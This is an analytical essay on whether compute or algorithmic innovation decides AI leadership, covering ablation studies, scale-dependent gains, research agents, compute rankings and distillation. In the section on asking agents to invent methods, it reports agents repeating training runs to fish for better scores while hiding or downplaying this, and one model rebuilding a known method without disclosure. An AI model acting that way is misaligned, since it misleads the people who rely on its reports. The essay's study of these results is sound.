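The usual experiment is an ablation, in which researchers take a complete training recipe, replace one component with an older alternative, and train the model again. They then count the FLOP each version needs to reach the same loss. The ratio of the older version's FLOP to the newer version's is the newer component's compute-equivalent gain.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about 20,000 times smaller than Llama 2 70B. The same MIT group ran the regression on 809 models. They retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, for each version because a setting that suits one version can make another perform worse. They set the target loss at 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. A model with that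 loss is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely options.

Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each processing step instead of after it. AdamW, now the usual rule for updating parameters from errors, gave 1.67 over a simpler rule. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) gave 1.17. The schedule for lowering the learning rate made less than 5% difference.

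The gains also shrank when Gundlach and colleagues combined them. They built a "Retro" transformer with four components put back to roughly their 2017 state. Multiplying the separate gains would make the modern transformer 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the gains, including the gain from switching designs, would make the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was 7.9 times as efficient.

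Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy to a car. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Testing each old part in a modern car therefore exaggerates how much its replacement contributed. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs, while single training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. Either way, adding up the improvements that separate papers report will overstate their joint effect.

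Even with generous allowances for things they didn't test, Gundlach and colleagues fall far short of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They allow 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each token, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the 7.9-fold gain from their tests, these allowances come to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

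### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gain in scale-dependent innovations. They trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each family:

L − 1.9 = A × C⁻ᵅ

This is the earlier power law with 1.9 added as the estimated lowest possible loss. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, so the changes made since 2017 help about equally at every size. The LSTM improves more slowly.

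The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with compute because their exponents differ. To match a transformer that used compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's, so it grows as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

The experiments directly show the transformer's advantage growing as the loss falls. To reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute that developers typically used in 2017 gives a 77-fold advantage, not far from the 60-fold gain that Ho and colleagues attributed to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

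The other scale-dependent innovation is the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and training data. Under the earlier rule, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla rule multiplies both by about 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from published formulas, without training models to measure it. They got 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7-fold at 10²³.

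They then extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. Because the gains from the innovations multiply, their logarithms add, so each innovation's share of the progress is the logarithm of its gain divided by the sum of all the logarithms.

| Change | Gain | log₁₀ of gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by the Kaplan rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
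| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent innovations together account for about 1,300-fold (352 × 3.7), or 88% of the 3,360-fold total on a logarithmic scale. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenization, many small innovations or an error in their exponents could explain the difference.

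### Who benefits from scale-dependent methods

Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they find that progress since 2012 may amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give from cheaper hardware over ten years. At the largest scales, they find a gain of thousands-fold.

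The exponents give the clearest reason. If two developers train LSTMs and one has ten times the compute, its avoidable error (the part above the floor) is about 14% lower than the other's. If both switch to transformers, the gap grows to about 19%. The switch leaves the poorer developer in the opening example better off in absolute terms but further behind.

Scale can also matter for finding a method, as Patel suggested to Sutskever. The Kaplan rule is a better example of this than the transformer, which already beat the LSTM several-fold in the smallest of these experiments, so a few chips would have been enough to notice its advantage. Later researchers traced the Kaplan rule's error partly to the small size of the models Kaplan and colleagues had tested, and correcting it took larger experiments.

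Scale-dependence also makes it hard to give a single rate of algorithmic progress, because an unchanged method can seem to keep improving as it is scaled up. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that when a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, its algorithmic efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant 2-fold advantage over ordinary transformers.

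### Weaknesses of the extrapolation

The largest transformer in these experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual count of six operations per parameter per token. The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation to a run about 65,000 times larger. Llama 2 70B used 60 times more compute than that run.

Small changes in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over such a wide range of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Without that fixed point, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the conclusion that scale matters is much better supported than the 3,360-fold estimate.

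The LSTM exponent is the least certain number. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate at eleven sizes. They also tried a two-layer version, which did worse than the one-layer version. They accept that more tuning might narrow the gap. All the models saw only 128 tokens of text at a time, far fewer than models in real use.

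They ran no experiments on data, although better data gave a larger gain than better recipes in Patel and Han's work. They cite other work in which most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, but that work also reports a 10-fold gain for the best new dataset. Their study also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning and reasoning models became important. They cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. If that gain grows with scale, it strengthens their case for compute, but nobody outside the companies has published the experiments that would show whether it does.

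The study also has a more basic limit as evidence about leadership. Most of its measured gain comes from the switch to transformers, which every leading developer had made before the present contest began. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all train transformers and all know the Chinchilla result. The experiments explain why a developer with little compute gained less from past breakthroughs, but they don't show whether a method that one company is keeping secret today is scale-dependent.

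### Methods that help at any size

The other kind of innovation helps at every scale, so it is the most promising kind for a developer with little compute. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call the two kinds compute-dependent and compute-independent. They studied whether restrictions on chip exports could stop a country's developers from improving their models.

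They first estimated gains from published results. They put the transformer's gain at 20-fold to 50-fold, because in the original paper it matched older translation systems that had used 23 to 52 times as much compute. They put the gain from mixture-of-experts at 7-fold to 11-fold. They classed both methods as compute-dependent, meaning that they need scale. The compute-independent methods on their list gave smaller gains, of 1.7-fold or less, although one of them, FlashAttention, makes training 2 to 4 times faster on the same chips without reducing the number of operations.

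The 11-fold figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on better chips and performed about as well or worse. The comparison is weak evidence about mixture-of-experts in particular because the two models differ in many other ways, as Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts with only a 2-fold gain, which they treat as the same at every scale. If Sanderson and colleagues are right that mixture-of-experts works best in very large models, the scale-dependent share of progress is higher than 88%.

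Sanderson and colleagues then trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Every run lasted 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the larger model needs to finish training. They calculated each method's gain by dividing the number of steps the baseline took by the number the modified model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

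| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The top three rows are compute-independent methods, which helped at both model sizes. The bottom two are compute-dependent methods, which hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. A developer who tested sparse attention only on the smaller model would have rejected it.

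The published losses don't quite fit these numbers. In the larger model, multi-query attention and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542), which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the definition above. So the gains of 0.93 and 0.96 are probably too low, and correcting them would make the dependence on compute stronger.

The table also shows that the combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell from 3.48 in the smaller model to 1.80 in the larger one, which Sanderson and colleagues mention only in passing. If that decline continued at larger sizes, these methods would help small developers more than large ones and would partly offset the advantage of scale. Two model sizes and unfinished training runs are too little evidence to establish such a trend. Gundlach and colleagues found that similar changes gave about the same gain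 throughout the range they tested.

### Asking AI agents to invent a method

People developed all of these methods. Developers now also run AI agents, which are models that work alone on a task for hours, writing code and launching experiments. If agents could do good research, a company could turn compute into better algorithms without hiring anyone.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation in which an agent has to invent a method for the later stages of training that beats a strong existing baseline. The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The two agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

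Neither Sol's nor Fable 5's method came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also overstated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own. A company that wanted to use this research would have to pay people to check it.

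Newer models did better, probably because their training data included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. The agents had trouble making the idea work even though they had probably seen it in training.

This test is the most relevant to the question of leadership because it requires a new method and compares the result with what people achieved. It is also narrow, covering one kind of method and a handful of models with a modest amount of compute. The standard is high, because SDPO is a published success, while many human attempts at a new training method also fail. The result shows that 3,000 GPU-hours and a 2026 agent don't reliably produce a good new algorithm, but it gives little idea of what a thousand times as much compute would produce.

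*ResearchGym* (2026) used a similar design, giving an agent the problem from a published paper but withholding the solution. An agent built on GPT-5 improved on the baseline in only 1 of 15 runs, but that run beat the human solution. Results like this make scale look more promising, because if one attempt in 15 succeeds and checking takes few resources, a company with enough compute can make more attempts. In the same experiments, though, progress levelled off after about nine hours, so running a single agent for longer didn't help much.

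### Easier and harder kinds of research

Agents do much better when they can immediately measure whether a change worked. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. It found about 20 that together cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by around 11%. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already tuned the program by hand and missed them. In a public competition to train such a model as fast as possible, the time has fallen from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records since May 2024. The organisers credit AI systems with helping on four recent records.

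These tuning gains resemble those from the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues ablated, which together helped much less than the transformer did. But newer agents seem to go beyond tuning. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, on a task of training a small image classifier quickly, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule, while Claude Fable introduced new ideas.

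In similar tests, agents have been weakest at judging which direction is worth pursuing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which two agents worked on open-ended research questions. They did the engineering, but dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and never seriously changed course. When reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats to their existing findings.

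Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice was as good or better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing one next step is much easier than running a project, and Anthropic picked the moments and judged the answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of largely software-based tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Many of those tasks have answers that a program can check, so the results are better evidence of engineering ability than of the ability to invent.

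### How much research agents already do

Companies instead measure how much of their own research work is done by agents. Anthropic rates this work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely with a person in more than 90% of the work. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

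Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company admits that no standard method exists and that using AI to assess AI's work is a risk. Rating errors alone can't easily explain such a large rise from under 1%, but the exact level means little outside Anthropic because other companies can't yet check it against their own figures.

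Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up the work it shares with people. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

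OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used them only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, these rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. Ho estimates that a junior research scientist at OpenAI is paid $350,000 a year, so at customer prices the heaviest users' agents cost several times as much as a junior colleague. OpenAI's own cost is lower, because those prices include a margin.

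OpenAI also found that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less than people did. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that it also had much more compute. These figures measure what goes into research, and a company can spend more on agents without finding better methods. Researchers who don't pay for agents themselves also have little reason to limit their use.

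People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. In OpenAI's own data, planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But agents can run long stretches of known work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes OpenAI leaving Sol to post-train a smaller model from a loosely worded prompt.

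### If compute could do the research

The debate over whether capital or algorithms decide leadership in AI is based on the assumptions that good ideas come from people and that a small company with excellent people can make up for having fewer chips. AI research agents weaken these assumptions because a company can run more of them by buying more compute.

In a simple model, automating research widens the lead of the developer with more compute. Suppose a developer's rate of algorithmic progress is the square root of its experiment compute multiplied by its research labour. The square root is only illustrative, and it means that both inputs matter and that adding more of just one gives diminishing returns. The richer developer has 1 unit of each. A developer with a tenth of the compute but equally good researchers progresses at √(0.1 × 1), or about 32% of the richer developer's speed, because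 its talent offsets part of the gap. If agents do the research instead, and the number a developer can run is proportional to its compute, the poorer developer loses that offset. Its labour also falls to a tenth, and it progresses at √(0.1 × 0.1), or 10% of the richer developer's speed.

The model leaves out several things that could help the poorer developer. That developer might have better agents, or use them better. It can also rent agents from the leader, if the leader sells access to its best model. And if experiments are the bottleneck, extra agents would add little for anyone. However, OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink, and that also favours whoever has the most chips.

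Automated research would probably make capital more important. The evidence so far suggests that automation has begun with engineering and tuning, while people still supply most of the new ideas. Until that changes, good researchers are worth more than before because each can direct many agents. A small company with unusual ideas could benefit if it can pay for the agents and their experiments.

If agents also learn to invent methods, a lead could become self-reinforcing. The company with the best model would have the best automated researchers, and it could keep them to itself by not releasing the model. The size of this advantage would still depend on whether its discoveries leak to rivals and whether they work without the leader's compute.

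## What individual companies spent and where they ranked

If compute decided leadership, ranking developers by compute would give the same order as ranking them by the quality of their models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures good enough to make this comparison for five American developers at the end of 2025. Its estimates are in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of work. They cover the chips each developer uses for research, training and serving customers, whether it owns or rents them.

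The table lists these estimates alongside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index for models released by 2 August 2026. Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of software task a model could complete. The last column, calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates, shows how many months the model came out after the first model from any developer that scored at least as high.

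| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (thousand H100e, 90% interval) | Highest-scoring model | Score | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 (1,251 to 2,185) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April | 161.7 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 (1,008 to 2,549) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February | 154.6 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 (842 to 1,717) | Claude Fable 5, June | 162.5 | 0 |
| Meta | 996 (606 to 1,638) | Muse Spark 1.1, July | 154.3 | 7 |
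| xAI | 615 (551 to 700) | Grok 4.5, July | 153.9 | 7 |
| Moonshot (China) | no estimate | Kimi K3, July | 157.3 | 4 |
| Alibaba (China) | no estimate | Qwen 3.8 Max, August | 156.4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek (China) | no estimate | DeepSeek V4 Flash, July | 154.4 | 8 |
| Z.ai (China) | no estimate | GLM-5.2, June | 152.0 | 7 |

The five American developers rank in a similar order by compute and by score, with a rank correlation of 0.7, where 1 would mean identical order. A random order would give 0.7 or more about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence that the two are related. Anthropic ranks higher on the index than its compute would suggest. Google DeepMind ranks lower, though it has released Gemini 4 models since August.

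The result also depends on whose compute one counts. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast from the start of the year, ranked Anthropic first on model quality and last on compute, and xAI second on compute and fourth on models. The rank correlation between compute and model quality is slightly negative (−0.3). The forecast counted planned data centres and all the compute of parent companies, and its rankings are the author's opinion rather than measurements.

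How much compute a parent company owns is a poor guide to how much its AI lab can use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Meta about a tenth. But Google rents out roughly half of its compute to cloud customers, and Meta uses much of its own to choose which posts and ads people see. OpenAI, which owns very little, used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and all five developers together probably used less than half. Google's large share of the world's compute has not put it far ahead of the other developers.

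### Anthropic against OpenAI

OpenAI had the top score on the index for 596 of the 635 days between September 2024, when it released its first reasoning models, and June 2026. Google led for the other 39 days, in two short periods. OpenAI also spent the most. Anthropic's cloud computing bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI.

Anthropic's models stayed close behind. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, released between February and May 2026, came eight, ten and twelve weeks after the first OpenAI models to score as high. To see whether the difference in compute would account for this, one can convert it into time:

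lag in years = log(rival's compute ÷ own compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If compute at the frontier grows 4-fold a year and better methods multiply its effect by another 3 to 10, effective compute grows 12-fold to 40-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, which amounted to about 1.5 times Anthropic's, would give it a lead of one to two months. Its cloud bills, about 2.4 times as large, would give it a lead of three to four months. The actual lag of two to three months falls between these two estimates. Up to May 2026, then, differences in spending explain the gap between the two companies quite well.

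In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and took first place on the index by 0.8 points, a margin well inside the index's error. Its compute spending had reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, while OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion over the year. Anthropic was probably spending no more than half as much as OpenAI, so even a tie is surprising.

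This is probably partly because OpenAI has far more users to serve. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research. At Anthropic, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware, serving customers took at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. Applying these shares to the December 2025 chip estimates leaves each company with about 870,000 H100e for research and training. The exact match is a coincidence, since the shares come from different periods and one is a share of spending rather than of compute. Still, the two companies probably differed much less in research compute than in total compute, and research compute is what ought to matter for the next model.

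Observers disagreed about whether Anthropic was right to spend less than OpenAI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that investors were rewarding Anthropic's discipline and losing interest in OpenAI's shares. taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argued that Anthropic would suffer for underestimating how much compute it needed. Anthropic now seems to hold the second view. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending grew about 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold for OpenAI.

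OpenAI retook first place in September with GPT-6 Astra, by two points, while Anthropic kept its lead in software engineering. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol one point below Anthropic's Fable 5 on its own index. Sol cost $1.04 per task and Fable 5 cost $2.75. The two companies have similar research budgets and similar models, and the data can't show whether better methods or luck decides which of them is ahead in a given month.

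### Meta and xAI

Meta's and xAI's positions are harder to explain by spending. By the same conversion, their disadvantage in chips relative to OpenAI should have put Meta two to three months behind and xAI three to five, but both were about seven months behind in July 2026. Moonshot and Alibaba were not as far behind, despite American restrictions on chip exports.

Training compute for individual models supports the same point. The table lists Epoch AI's estimates of training compute alongside index scores and marks the estimates that Epoch AI calls speculative.

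| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
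| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.2 |

GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and, on these figures, beat it by three points with about an eighth of the compute. The earlier comparison of these two models put the ratio at a fifth, so the figures are rough. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out five months after Grok 4 and scored within half a point of it with less than a hundredth of the compute.

When xAI, a company founded in 2023, released Grok 4, the model was only 0.6 points behind the best in the world. A very large training run had brought xAI near the top, but the company didn't stay there. Its Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April 2026, scored three points lower than the Grok 4.20 it had released in February.

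xAI then agreed to rent out its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year including part of a second site. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100e, nearly half of what xAI was using in December 2025. This is what Dylan Patel's argument about revenue per chip would predict, since the company with the better-selling model could afford to pay more for the chips than they were worth to their owner.

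In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133, almost 12 points below the leader, which, unlike Maverick, was a reasoning model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by offering top researchers enormous pay and promising them "industry-leading levels of compute". A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was six points below the leader and about five months behind. Meta's money let it narrow the gap this much within a year, which most developers could not have done. By July, however, its lag had grown to seven months.

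There are signs of further recovery. On *DAYJOB*, a tax-work test made by Surge AI, which sells training data, Meta's Muse Wonder passed 6% of attempts and Grok 4.7 passed 5%, just above GPT-6 Astra at 4.8%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 10.8%. With pass rates this low, a few lucky attempts could reorder the middle of the list.

### How far behind Chinese and open-weight developers are

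The record of Chinese developers counts against the view that good algorithms are enough to lead. DeepSeek has invented methods that drew attention across the field, including multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that grades a group of answers against each other. Yet every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

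Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lags of open-weight and Chinese models overlap. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months and seven points. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months and eight points. By the rough equivalence above, a model eight points ahead can complete software tasks about three times as long.

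The four-month lag and the eight-point gap between open-weight and closed models don't match. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points should take nearly seven months to make up. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the lag in months is shortest on the day a new open-weight model arrives, while the gap in points widens every time a closed developer releases a model before the next open-weight one. The gap sounds smaller when it is given in months.

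Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is the strongest open-weight model in the August scores. At 157.3 it was five points below Fable 5, and about four months behind the first model to score as high. Artificial Analysis had it within three points of Fable 5 at roughly a third of the cost per task. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

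The gap is larger on other tests. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On the Surge AI tax test, Kimi K3 passed none of its attempts and GLM-5.3 passed 0.4%. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do. If so, the four-month figure is too low.

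China's lag behind the United States could still grow or shrink. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that the capability gap has stayed about constant because the compute gap has. He thinks new American data centres and the export restrictions could widen the compute gap in the near term, and that China is unlikely to narrow it much over the next two or three years. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), has said that the gap may already be widening. However, Chinese developers can rent chips abroad, and some chips apparently reach China illegally. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes as consistent with smuggling.

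### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

The best-known example of a poor developer catching up with a rich one is DeepSeek matching OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024 and the full o1 on 17 December. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights on 20 January 2025, and technology shares then fell sharply. R1 used perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute.

DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 on the index. That was four points above o1-preview, the version OpenAI had first shown the public four months earlier, and three points below o1, OpenAI's newest model, which was five weeks old.

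DeepSeek took much longer to close the three-point gap with OpenAI's o1 than the headlines suggested. Its first model to score above o1 on Epoch AI's list appeared in September 2025, nine months after o1. DeepSeek learned the new method in one training run, but it took until April 2026 to pass the score of o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025.

The tenfold figure depends on Ho's guess for o1, which assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that the reinforcement learning added little compute. The figure also compares only the final runs, so it leaves out DeepSeek's and OpenAI's research and failed experiments. Ho thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

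The episode partly supports each side of the dispute between capital and algorithms. The new method put o1 13 points above the previous month's GPT-4o model, almost as much as the top score now rises in a year, and no one got that gain from a bigger pretraining run. But a company with a lot of compute found the method, and it had exclusive use of it for only months. Google released a reasoning model the day after R1, and Anthropic released one in February. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had rebuilt the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

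Leads have become shorter. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023. The longest lead since then, o1's, lasted just over three months.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Ho considers whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or distilling the leaders' models. Each approach would have to help the developer with less compute much more than it helps the leaders, because an improvement that helps everyone equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

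Ho concludes that poor AI developers probably invent new methods more slowly than rich ones. Checking whether an idea works at scale takes compute, some of the best ideas help large runs more, and rich companies pay researchers more. Most of the famous methods came from companies with plenty of compute. There is a reasonable argument that scarcity helps research, because a developer short of compute has to look for savings and can take more risk on strange ideas, since a failed run costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Ho accepts this argument but thinks the other factors outweigh it.

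The record is biased toward that conclusion, because a rich company's invention becomes a famous product, while a poor company's is absorbed into someone else's. I think Ho's point still holds because, as R1 illustrates, DeepSeek publishes what it finds. Even if it invents as fast as OpenAI, OpenAI can use its findings with ten times the compute.

Once a developer has shown that something is possible, others put effort into copying it that they would not have risked before. Ho's main example outside language models is RoseTTAFold, the academic reproduction of AlphaFold 2. With about half the training compute, it came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, scoring 80.3% against 90.2% on a standard measure of how well a predicted protein shape matches the real one.

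He doubts that copying is worth close to a factor of ten. One economic study he cites found that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a real but modest benefit. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not freed them from doing research. Copying also goes both ways, especially when the poorer developer publishes its weights.

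Copying a rival's method also takes time, because even a developer that understood it perfectly on the day of release would still have to train a model, which Ho supposes takes three months. Observed lags are consistent with that minimum. R1 came four months after o1-preview, and the smallest gap between Chinese and American models since 2023 was also four months.

For Ho, distillation provides the best evidence that a poorly funded developer can gain on a rich one. Strictly, distillation means training a small model on the full set of probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. The term is now usually used more loosely, for training only on the teacher's text, which anyone with access to the teacher can do.

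The amount of compute that distillation saves varies widely with the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, they performed as well as models pretrained with several times more compute on a set of hard science questions, and hundreds of times more or better on a set of mathematics problems. The savings are smaller on tests that cover many subjects. Olmo 3, an open model whose recipe included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, but distillation can account for only part of that. Ho bases his guess of a several-fold saving on this mixed evidence.

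Distillation needs surprisingly little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each exchange was 10,000 tokens long, as the researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, MiniMax would have had 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used. Lambert and Ho both think this amount of data could noticeably improve a model.

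Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much their models improved. Ho mentions another kind of evidence, a comparison of the words that different models overuse. It suggests that DeepSeek switched at some point from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but Ho doesn't put much weight on it. He has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

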